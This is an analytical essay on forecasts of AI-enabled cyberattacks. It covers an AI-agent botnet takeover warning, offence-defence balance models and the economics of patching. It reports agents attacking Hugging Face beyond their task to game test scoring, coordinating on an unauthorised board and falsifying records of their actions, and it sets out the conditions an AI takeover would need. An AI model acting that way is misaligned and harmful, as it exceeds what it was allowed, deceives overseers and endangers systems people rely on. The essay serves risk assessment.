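Attar and Habib argued that investors should pay attention to such outages even when nobody knows whether an attacker was involved, because markets will have moved by the time the cause is clear. This is sensible advice for someone who can reverse a trade the next week, but it is a bad way to count attacks because it would include ordinary software failures.

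The forecast from the leaders Axios interviewed has the same ambiguity. VandeHei and Allen describe the leaders' best case as regular outages and small scares, such as losing access to a bank or to air travel for a day, because everyone will be upgrading their systems at once. Engineers' mistakes during these upgrades could therefore make 2027 look as the leaders predicted, even if attackers achieved very little.

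### How much does the absence of a catastrophe prove?

Attackers have had open-weight models with serious hacking ability for only about five months. If Bridgewater's one-in-three annual risk had applied throughout that time, spread evenly over the year, the chance of five months without a catastrophe would have been (2/3)^(5/12), or about 84%. With a 1% annual risk, it would have been nearly 100%. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore favours the 1% figure by only about 1.2 to 1.

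The period before the summer is weaker evidence still, because restricted access and safeguards kept most attackers from using the strongest models' hacking abilities.

People also take time to learn to use a new tool. Attar and Habib think attackers have learned less than defenders about using AI, and note that attackers still keep a person involved instead of letting AI run whole operations. The recent calm is therefore a poor guide to 2027, although criminals may remain slower than forecasters expect.

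Some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions using one stealthy malware program lasted 393 days on average, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators may never learn how the attackers got in.

This can explain why nobody has seen preparations for a large attack, but not why no large attack has happened, because people would notice a regional blackout or a payment system outage within minutes.

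Defenders may also have prevented some of the damage, for instance by repairing flaws through Project Glasswing. A warning can look wrong because it prompted people to fix their systems. But this explanation needs evidence, because anyone could use it to excuse a warning that really was wrong. It explains little about 2025, when organisations patched more slowly than the year before.

These explanations will become less persuasive with time. If powerful open-weight models remain freely available and the annual risk is one in three, the chance of two years without large-scale damage is about 44%, and the chance of five is about 13%.

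### What would count against the warnings?

Bridgewater's forecast needs a definition of "economically destabilizing" before November 2027, or people will argue afterwards about whether an attack qualified. One reasonable threshold would be an attack that costs at least $10 billion, roughly as much as NotPetya, or that closes a large country's payment system for several days. If no such attack happens, the forecast becomes slightly less credible, for the reasons above.

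Bridgewater's other claims are easier to test. Attar and Habib expect incidents to keep growing exponentially unless governments act together and forcefully. If the number of exploited zero-days levelled off by mid-2027 without such action, that would be stronger evidence against their account than one year without a disaster.

The long-running studies will start to provide evidence about these warnings in 2027. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, which includes the release of Mythos Preview and the first few months of capable open-weight models. A large rise in breaches that begin with an exploited flaw would support the warnings, especially if organisations were patching no more slowly than before. If neither the share nor the number of such breaches changed much, that would count against the warnings.

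To test the leaders' forecast, someone would have to count the days on which an attack, rather than a faulty update, cut large numbers of people off from banking, travel, power or water. If such days are no more common by May 2028 than they were in 2025, the forecast will have failed, even if there have been many outages from other causes.

If the predicted damage does not happen, anyone who credits defenders should have to show that attackers tried much more often and that organisations patched much faster than the 43-day median Verizon reported. If attempts had not increased and patching was still slow, the more likely explanation would be that the warnings were too pessimistic.

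## Could AI agents take over the internet within a year?

Dario Amodei's botnet warning is unusual because it has a deadline. On 12 September 2026, he wrote that he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya. The window runs from March to September 2027, so the forecast is unresolved.

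Amodei makes the forecast in a single sentence of an essay about why AI companies should slow down, and he gives two reasons for the forecast. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI models increasingly help build their successors. He also thinks the Hugging Face incident in July showed how badly a swarm can behave, and that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe.

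Amodei warned against treating the incident as one company's failure. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, breached three organisations' systems during security tests, and that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

### What happened in July

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

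The agents divided the work and formed a hierarchy. When the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with a larger one, and the successor gave jobs to the others. Some agents risked their own test results on experiments that might help the group, according to Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

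Accounts of the motive differ slightly. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *AI #178*, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Down To Earth says they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. Either way, the agents wanted a better score, not money or control of the internet.

Much of this comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, complained in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026) that nobody with cybersecurity experience had contributed. Their investigation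 is therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how difficult the break-in was, and Amodei's extrapolation depends on both.

The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability. The main model was an internal one that the public couldn't use. Sabin lists the reduced safeguards as a weakness in Amodei's argument, and they do make the incident a poor guide to what public models will do. But developers test their strongest models this way before release, so a more capable rogue swarm could well start under the same conditions.

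### The missing mechanism

Martin called the botnet forecast "not a credible warning". He objected, Johnson reports, that Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their work.

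This is a fair criticism. A detailed plan would help attackers, so Amodei had a reason to be vague about methods. But he could have said which steps today's models fail at, and why he expects them to succeed within a year. Without that, readers have to work out for themselves what a takeover would require. It would need at least these five things:

- entry: the agents break into a very large number of different systems
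- computing power: they have enough hardware to keep their models running
- coordination: they work together across the internet while defenders try to stop them
- persistence: they keep control after people discover them
- failure to respond: developers, network operators and governments don't stop them in time

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. At 80% each, the figure would be about 33%. These numbers are made up, and the conditions aren't independent, because agents that are extremely good at breaking in could also steal computing power and find new machines to replace the ones they lose. Multiplying the five chances therefore probably underestimates the chance of a takeover.

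### Breaking into everything, or into enough

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, partly because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian feature, reports a similar view from Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey. He thinks it is hard to design a botnet that would survive in every part of the internet, and notes that traffic tends to route around damage.

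Variety among machines is a very good defence against malware with a fixed set of exploits, because such malware can't infect a machine that lacks those flaws. It is a weaker defence against an agent that can study each machine and try other attacks, though it would still slow the agents down and force them to use more computing power.

MK also reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent AI sceptic, called it absurd to think that the whole internet is vulnerable. He doubted that anyone could disable or control Cloudflare, Google or Amazon Web Services for long without a state's involvement. In support, he cited AISI's April finding that Mythos could attack only small, weakly defended systems by itself. The Zero Energy results have since made that finding out of date, but solving the range falls far short of controlling Google.

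Some security executives answer that a swarm wouldn't need to break into everything. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough to have a global impact. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

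The CrowdStrike outage, in which one supplier's failure cost $5.4 billion, supports Madduluri's argument. Rogue agents have also already targeted a supplier. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used source of ready-made code, in May 2026.

This is a good argument that a swarm could do serious damage, but it supports a smaller claim than Amodei's. It would take about 37 losses of that size to reach $200 billion, and CrowdStrike's customers were recovering from a mistake rather than fighting a botnet for control of their machines. Madduluri's own claim that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" is much easier to believe.

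Dhamani thought the more useful question was what "take over" means in practice. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes Amodei's concern as a takeover of "much of the internet", although he wrote "the entire internet". The difference matters for judging the forecast, because a botnet could cover much of the internet without touching the best-defended companies.

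### Where would the computing power come from?

In remarks Johnson quotes, Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who had told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a frontier model once a company deployed it, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait said such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost entirely in data centres.

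Tait's objection is strong against Coxon's picture but weaker against Amodei's. In a botnet, the hijacked machines take orders from somewhere else, so a frontier model could direct one without leaving its data centre. The July agents didn't have to move OpenAI's model onto Hugging Face's computers to attack the company. However, a swarm like that would last only until its developer noticed it and switched it off.

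Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues that an AI swarm would cost more to run than an ordinary botnet, which runs on hijacked devices at little ongoing expense. A swarm needs models and the computing power to run them, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The developer of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and even with an open-weight model someone has to pay for the computing.

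The Zero Energy results give a rough idea of how much cost would limit a takeover. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per network, taking over 100,000 similar networks would cost about $17 million, ignoring failed attempts, active defenders and the expense of keeping control. A state could easily afford that, but most criminal gangs couldn't. A swarm acting on its own would have to charge it to someone's account without anyone questioning the charges, so the cost may matter less as a barrier than as a way to detect the swarm.

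According to MK, Hugging Face engineer Niels Rogge dismissed the takeover claim as nonsense and blamed the July breach on poor human oversight and an amount of computing power that only OpenAI has.

The main reply to both Tait and Lee is that smaller open-weight models don't need a data centre. Willison was running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop in November 2026. Suitable chips are also common. Before the AI boom, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that a research prototype powered by a small open-weight model could spread by itself through an isolated laboratory network, although every machine there was vulnerable and none had active defences.

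That result weakens Lee's point about payment, because the owners of hijacked machines pay to run the software on them. It weakens Tait's point less, because his was about the most capable models. Models small enough for a laptop are much weaker than the ones Amodei has in mind, and most hijacked devices couldn't run even a laptop-sized model. Today's state-linked botnets consist mainly of home and small-office routers and internet-connected gadgets, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Such devices could extend a swarm's reach but would add almost nothing to its ability to plan.

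This could change as small models improve. Lawfare has argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. If that happened by the summer of 2027, Tait's objection would be much weaker. Nothing published so far suggests it will happen that soon, and it is less likely because open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### After someone notices

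Coordination is the condition with the best evidence. The July agents organised themselves without instructions. Franzen also describes an earlier case in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, and reports that researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in a similar way. But nobody was trying to break up these groups while they formed. A swarm spread across the internet would have to keep working together while network operators cut off its machines and blocked its communication channels.

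Ordinary botnets show that persistence is possible, at least on a smaller scale. The NCSC believes most China-linked hacking groups use networks of hijacked devices, which their operators constantly update. An international police operation disrupted a botnet called SocGholish, but Lawfare compared such takedowns to mowing the lawn. A botnet can survive the loss of many machines if it keeps infecting new ones.

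These botnets also survive partly because the harm they do is tolerable. Someone whose router is secretly relaying a spy's traffic may never notice, and an internet provider has little reason to cut off thousands of paying customers over it. A botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would get a much stronger response. Providers could disconnect whole groups of customers, and governments could order data centres to shut down the hardware running the models. Even if these measures worked, they would be expensive and might add a good deal to the damage.

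The July incident gives little reason to think people would respond quickly. OpenAI noticed the problem only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and the agents falsified some records of their actions, which could mislead an investigator. OpenAI has at least been willing to stop once it finds a problem. After another escape in September, it said it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline that ran beside *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026).

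An attack on the whole internet would be far easier to notice than an attack on one company. The dangerous period would be early, after a swarm had spread widely but before it had damaged anything. A swarm that stayed hidden for weeks would be much harder to remove than one that started breaking things on the first day. In the Astra results reported by Irregular, skill at avoiding detection barely improved, which suggests that staying hidden may be one of the harder conditions to meet by September 2027.

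### "Able to" and "will"

Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. He was forecasting that the ability might exist, not that anyone or anything would use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* kept that distinction, but a reader who remembers only "AI could take over the internet within a year" would miss most of it.

An attack would also need someone or something to start it. A state might build a botnet like this to use in a war, although damage on that scale would probably hurt its own economy too. Criminals usually want victims who can still pay. The goal of a swarm acting on its own is harder to predict. The July agents were trying to get a higher test score, and agents like them would have no particular reason to wreck the internet. They might still seize many computers, since extra computing power is useful for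 almost any task, and the damage could be a side effect.

The most important disagreement behind the forecast is probably whether future agents will behave this way. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented the July incident largely as a problem of weak test environments and supervision. He thinks the real problem is that the models pursue tasks by means they know their users don't want, and he expects this to get worse by default. If he is right, stronger containment will help for a while, but each new generation of models will be harder to contain.

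Woodward and Marcus put the responsibility on people. Woodward regards AI as a tool that wouldn't decide to take over the internet by itself, and Marcus couldn't see how a takeover would happen without glaring negligence by the developers. The July incident makes these views less reassuring, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and security specialists have already called the episode negligent. If companies racing each other are sometimes negligent, an attack that requires negligence is still possible.

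The warning may also change the outcome. Amodei wanted companies to limit the pace of AI progress and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed within hours and promised to admit such evaluators too. If the companies slow down and no takeover happens in 2027, the slowdown could help explain why, provided they can show what they delayed or changed.

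Homeland Security News Wire calls for the kind of discipline that physicists showed in 1942, when they feared that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and calculated that it could not. Down To Earth argues instead that people buy insurance without knowing whether their house will flood. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither shows how much to spend, because nobody has equations for a swarm of AI agents like those the physicists used, or records of past cases like those insurers have for floods. The closest substitute is to test the five conditions separately.

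### How to judge it in September 2027

Like Bridgewater's forecast, Amodei's needs definitions in advance. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check most of them.

| What has happened by 12 September 2027 | Fair verdict |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents have controlled machines in most countries and on many kinds of system for at least 30 days after defenders began removing them, with damage of $100 billion or more | Right about the ability and the scale |
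| AI agents have caused at least $10 billion of damage through a few suppliers, but defenders removed them within days | Right to expect serious damage, wrong about a lasting takeover |
| No such attack, but independent tests show that agents can meet the technical conditions against active defenders | Probably right about the ability |
| No such attack, and agents clearly fail at one or more of those conditions in the same tests | Probably wrong about the ability |
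| No such attack and no adequate tests | Unresolved |

The first two rows should also record who started the attack. An attack directed by a government or a gang would confirm Amodei's view of what the agents can do, but not his fear that they would do it unprompted. An attack by a swarm that nobody had directed would support both.

The third and fourth rows depend on tests that evaluators could start now. A useful cyber range would contain many kinds of systems and a human security team that fights back. The agents would have to run only on hardware they had taken over inside the range, and evaluators would record how long they kept control after the team discovered them. AISI's planned Zero Energy runs from outside the network would help show whether agents can break in. No range can reproduce the whole internet, so success would show only that the main obstacles were gone.

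Anthropic's October warning about self-copying models allows an earlier check, because it concerned the end of 2026. Self-copying is a narrower ability than a takeover and bears directly on Tait's objection. In January, Anthropic could publish whether its best model can copy itself in a sealed test, what hardware the copies needed and how much weaker they were than the original. If the copies still needed a data centre, a botnet that survives its developer's attempts to shut it down would look considerably less likely by September.

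## Will AI help attackers or defenders more, and for how long?

In their June 2026 consultation, the US National Academies predicted that AI would probably favour attackers at first but could eventually leave defenders in a much stronger position than they are in today. If so, the next few years could be more dangerous than the more distant future, even though AI will be far more capable by then. By contrast, Amodei assumes in his botnet warning that the danger will grow as AI improves.

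The consultation gives no dates for either period, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but it does show what to aim for. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) quotes Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer and co-author of the consultation, as saying that the central task was to "shorten the interval between these two regimes".

### What is the balance a balance of?

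Specialists discuss this question in terms of the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a change makes attacking or defending relatively cheaper and more successful. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 to explain when states have reason to attack one another. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that people now use the phrase for several outcomes, including how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much inconvenience people put up with to stay safe.

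The damage from attacks and the cost of defense don't always move together. Suppose a bank doubles its security budget because of AI and loses no more money to thieves than before. The balance has moved against the bank if we measure it by cost, but not if we measure it by damage.

AI could also help defenders more than attackers without putting defenders ahead. Scholars have argued for decades about which side has the advantage in cyberspace, and more of them seem to think attackers do. Lohn doesn't take a side in that debate and considers only which way AI will shift the balance.

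### Why attackers might gain first

The National Academies' main argument is that AI speeds up an attacker's work more than a defender's. An attacker can use AI to research targets, find flaws and deceive people in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and much of that work still has to wait for meetings and scheduled maintenance.

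Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders, so unpredictable AI behavior hurts them less. A criminal whose AI agent fails against 49 companies and gets into the fiftieth may be very happy with the result. A hospital will probably stop letting an AI system install patches if one patch in 50 takes down its patient records. Guo and colleagues make a similar argument, and the National Academies add that today's AI models come with no clear guarantees about how they will behave.

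Guo and colleagues note that many defensive tools also work for attackers, so defenders may not be able to solve the problem by building better tools. A program that finds flaws in your own software can find them in someone else's, and one that explains the cause of a flaw helps people write exploits as well as patches.

Defenders could still gain the advantage later. Many organisations now test their systems only occasionally and fix what they find. The National Academies think AI could make this a continuous process in which finding flaws, repairing them and watching for intruders each inform the others. Guo and colleagues also hope for more software with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has specified properties. Such proofs have required a great deal of expert labour (tens of person-years for seL4, a small operating-system core), but AI could greatly reduce it.

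The National Academies say defenders' later advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination, and Nadya Bliss, another co-author, stresses incentives. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Secure programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came later, partly in response to serious attacks. This precedent suggests that the dangerous period could last for years even if people know roughly what to do.

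### More effort on both sides

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at the University of Oxford, gave a more general reason to expect this order. In their models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours the attacker while both are investing little and the defender once both are investing a lot.

Garfinkel and Dafoe used a ground invasion to illustrate how growth on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. When both armies are small, the defender can't guard the whole border, and a few more invaders can exploit the gaps. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought software flaws could work the same way. AI matters here because cheap automated searching for flaws resembles a large increase in investment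 by both sides.

A toy model makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a share q of them, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker finds 100q flaws, but the defender has fixed a share q of those, so the attacker can still use

100q(1 − q)

In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and defenders fix the ones they find. If each side finds 10%, attackers have nine usable flaws on average. At 50% they have 25, and at 90% they have nine again. Better searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. In this model, a world with very capable AI is as safe as one with hardly any, but the risk is higher in between.

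The assumption of independence could be wrong. If both sides use similar models and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has no usable flaws. Guo and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that the randomness in AI models leads attackers and defenders to different flaws. With as little overlap as possible, the attacker has 50 usable flaws instead of 25 at the midpoint, when each side finds half. When each side finds 90%, however, the attacker has at most ten, because the defender missed only ten. Overlap therefore matters most in the middle of the transition.

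Nobody knows what q is for real software. Curl's experience suggests that a single search can miss a lot, since other people found many more flaws soon after the Mythos Preview scan. Developers also keep adding code to real programs, so the supply of flaws isn't fixed. If AI helps them write new code faster than it helps them check it, the pool of 100 flaws will grow.

### When the repairs don't arrive

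The least realistic assumption is that finding a flaw fixes it. A customer is protected only after installing the patch. Let r be the share of available patches that a customer has installed when the attacker arrives. The number of usable flaws then becomes 100q(1 − qr):

| Share of flaws each side finds | All patches installed | Half installed | None installed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
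| 30% | 21 | 25.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 21 | 45.5 | 70 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |

In this model, if the customer installs half of the patches, the attacker's total keeps rising as AI improves, though more slowly, and the defender never gains the later advantage. Better AI on both sides can eventually help the defender only if the customer installs more than half of the patches.

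The last column describes a system that nobody maintains, such as an old hospital scanner or a forgotten router, and even its figures are too optimistic. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so the defender's searching protects people who install the patches but makes things worse for those who don't. If patches always reveal the flaw, an attacker facing an unpatched machine can use every flaw that either side has found. That makes 19 flaws instead of ten when each side finds 10%, and 75 instead of 50 when each finds 50%.

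A programme such as Project Glasswing can help a browser that updates automatically and harm a factory whose machines run old copies of the same code. Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, because attackers would keep looking even if they stopped. But money for finding flaws should probably come with money for installing fixes and retiring equipment that can't receive them.

### Eighteen asymmetries

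The toy model covers only software flaws. Lohn collected a much wider set of arguments from earlier research, nine for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. Several of them pull against each other, and which one wins often depends on the organisation:

| Advantage for attackers | Advantage for defenders | What could decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They need only one success | Attackers must get through every defence | Whether the defences work separately or share a weakness |
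| They choose when to strike | Attacks take time | Whether anyone is watching at night |
| Targets are easy to find | Defenders control the layout of their networks | Whether the organisation ever changes that layout |
| Defence has to be reliable | Defence can be resilient | Whether backups work and staff can manage without computers |
| Defence involves more bureaucracy | There are more defenders than attackers | Whether defenders share what they learn |

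AI could help attackers and defenders at the same time. For example, it lets an attacker try many more targets in search of one success, and it could let a small company check every alert instead of a few.

Needing only one success helps attackers more than it may seem. In the toy model, when both sides find 90% of the flaws and the defender's customers install every patch, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average, and the chance of having none is less than one in 10,000. Each side would have to find about 99.3% of the flaws for there to be a 50% chance that the attacker has none. So an organisation that relies on flawless software will probably lose, whichever side AI helps more.

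An attacker usually needs more than a usable flaw. They may still have to reach other machines, find the valuable data and avoid detection, and the defender can stop them at any of these stages. The time an attack takes used to be one of the defender's more dependable advantages. If AI agents can do in hours what used to take weeks, organisations can keep that advantage only by responding faster too.

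Lohn concluded that cybersecurity has too many aspects to give a single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence, and he called his judgements on the separate arguments preliminary. His conclusion doesn't contradict the National Academies, who were predicting the overall direction, but it is a good reason to distrust any prediction of that direction based on one asymmetry. For example, it is true both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence, and people tend to cite whichever supports their view.

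### What did experts expect?

Guo and colleagues also surveyed specialists in AI and security by emailing a questionnaire to colleagues in universities and industry and asking them to pass it on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished it and 35 answered the question about whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more. The scale ran from 0 (only attackers would benefit) to 100 (only defenders would), with 50 meaning equal benefit.

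| Period | Average score | Approximate margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next 2 years | 34.2 | 26 to 43 |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 | 36 to 51 |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 | 41 to 59 |

The respondents expected attackers to benefit more at first and defenders to catch up within about ten years. This supports the first half of the National Academies' prediction better than the second, because on average the respondents did not expect defenders to pull ahead. If AI helped both sides equally, attackers would keep any advantage they already have.

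The margins in the table are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample, which they weren't. People tend to forward questionnaires to others who think like them. Many respondents were also fairly new to cybersecurity. Of the 43 who reported their experience, 22 had three years or less, although 14 had more than ten.

Respondents' ten-year answers varied widely, although they averaged out to about a tie. The standard deviation was 26 points, so perhaps a third of respondents gave scores below 24 or above 76. Some apparently expected a large advantage for defenders and others for attackers. The survey also came out in 2025, before Mythos Preview.

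The more detailed answers are probably more useful, because they identify the bottleneck in defence. Respondents expected AI to carry out attack tasks without help sooner than defensive tasks. Of five stages of defence, from testing systems to installing fixes, they thought installing fixes would benefit least from AI over the next three to five years. In a literature search that ended in August 2025, Guo and colleagues found no work specifically about using AI for that stage. In the toy model, this corresponds to raising q without changing r.

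Respondents to a newer survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, were also optimistic about defence but worried about the near future. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than eight in ten thought AI would very likely improve every defensive ability listed, while 57% said it was helping attackers more in the near term. They thought the most serious gaps in defence were institutional rather than technical, such as slow responses and poor coordination. If they are right, better models alone won't close those gaps.

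### How long is the head start?

Defenders can get ahead if they receive a more capable model first, but that advantage largely ends once attackers can download an equally good open-weight model. The length of the head start therefore depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag by matching open-weight models with older closed models that had performed about equally well. It used its set of 70 short tasks and The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

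| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM 5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at the time, so AISI based its range of 4 to 7 months on that model's two results. The range had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave the simulated networks less weight because it had fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled with long tasks in general.

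Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM 5.3 doesn't show that the gap had widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation of another Chinese model also fitted AISI's estimate.

A single estimate of how far one model lags behind another can hide large differences between skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits. Z.ai, the model's developer, reported these figures. If Z.ai tested the public version of Fable 5, which sends cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, the CyberGym comparison makes GLM 5.3 look stronger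 than it is relative to Fable 5. Even so, defenders may have almost no head start in finding flaws and a head start of several months in exploiting them.

A lag of only months can still be a large gap in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in the spring of 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM 5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was only months behind.

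Once released, an open-weight model may be cheap as well as unrestricted. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM 5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models.

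Low prices change which victims are worth attacking. In Guo and colleagues' economic model, an attack pays if the chance of success times the value of the target exceeds the cost. If a target is worth $1,000 to a criminal, an attempt costing $85 pays only if it succeeds more than 8.5% of the time. At $1.19, the success rate only has to exceed about 0.12%. DeepSeek V4-Pro may not reach even that rate against a real company, since it got less far than the Claude models. Still, falling prices are most dangerous for small organisations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time. Cheap defensive tools would also help these organisations most, if they have someone who can use them.

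### Months of warning, weeks of patching

A lag of 4 to 7 months is roughly three to five times the median of 43 days that organisations took to fully patch a flaw in Verizon's 2026 study. This comparison may overstate how much time the lag gives defenders, because the 43 days presumably covers only finished repairs. If about three-quarters of repairs are unfinished, as they were for the flaws on the US government's list, the median for all repairs must be longer or impossible to calculate.

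Installing the patch is also only the last step. Suppose it takes 30 days to find and confirm a flaw with a new model, and the software's maker takes another 60 to write and release a fix. Both numbers are invented, but adding the 43 days for installation gives a total of 133. A typical organisation would then finish about 80 days before attackers had an equivalent model if the lag were seven months, but about 11 days after they had one if it were four.

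The hypothetical 60 days may be too short. On Anthropic's public list in September, reports still waiting for an outcome outnumbered fixed flaws by about ten to one. Many of the waiting reports were probably minor or mistaken, but someone has to check them to find out.

In the toy model, slow patching reduces the benefit defenders get from having a better model first. Suppose attackers have an open-weight model that finds 50% of flaws, while defenders have a newer closed model that finds 70%. If customers install every patch, attackers have 15 usable flaws out of 100, compared with 25 if both sides had the older model. If customers install only half of the patches, attackers have 32.5 instead of 37.5, so the better model removes half as many usable flaws (5 rather than 10).

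A head start helps defenders even less when the fix for a flaw is public. An attacker who can study the fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw, and by late 2026 attackers often needed only days to start exploiting a newly disclosed one. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is far too slow for these flaws, however long the strongest models stay closed.

The National Academies treat controlled access, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distributing models as measures that give defenders more time but are unlikely to last. That seems right, though the time can still be valuable. Three more months would let many organisations finish repairs they had already started, but would do almost nothing for a water company with no plan to replace its old control computers.

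The advantage may therefore pass from attackers to defenders at different times for different systems. This could happen fairly soon for browsers and phones that update themselves, since most users get a fix within days or weeks of its release. Organisations that patch slowly could remain in the dangerous transition period for years. Better AI will keep helping attackers exploit equipment that nobody maintains until someone disconnects or replaces that equipment.

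## Which assumptions decide what should come first?

A government that wants less harm from cyberattacks could pay hospitals to replace old equipment, hire fraud investigators or test new AI models before their release. The best choice depends on how much harm each option would prevent, not only on whether present or future AI poses the larger risk. If nobody knows how to reduce the larger risk, the next dollar will do more good elsewhere.

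### Two programmes at the same price

The expected yearly loss from a risk is the chance that it happens in a given year multiplied by the damage if it does. An attack with a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected yearly loss of $2 billion. A measure's cost-effectiveness is the expected loss it avoids per dollar spent.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, each costing $1 billion a year. All the numbers here are invented. Programme A tackles present misuse, which costs $50 billion every year, and cuts that loss by 10%, saving $5 billion. Programme B prepares for an attack with much more capable AI that would cost $500 billion, and would cut that loss by 5%, or $25 billion. Since the attack may not happen, B's expected saving is $25 billion times p, the yearly probability of the attack. The programmes tie when

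25p = 5, so p = 20%

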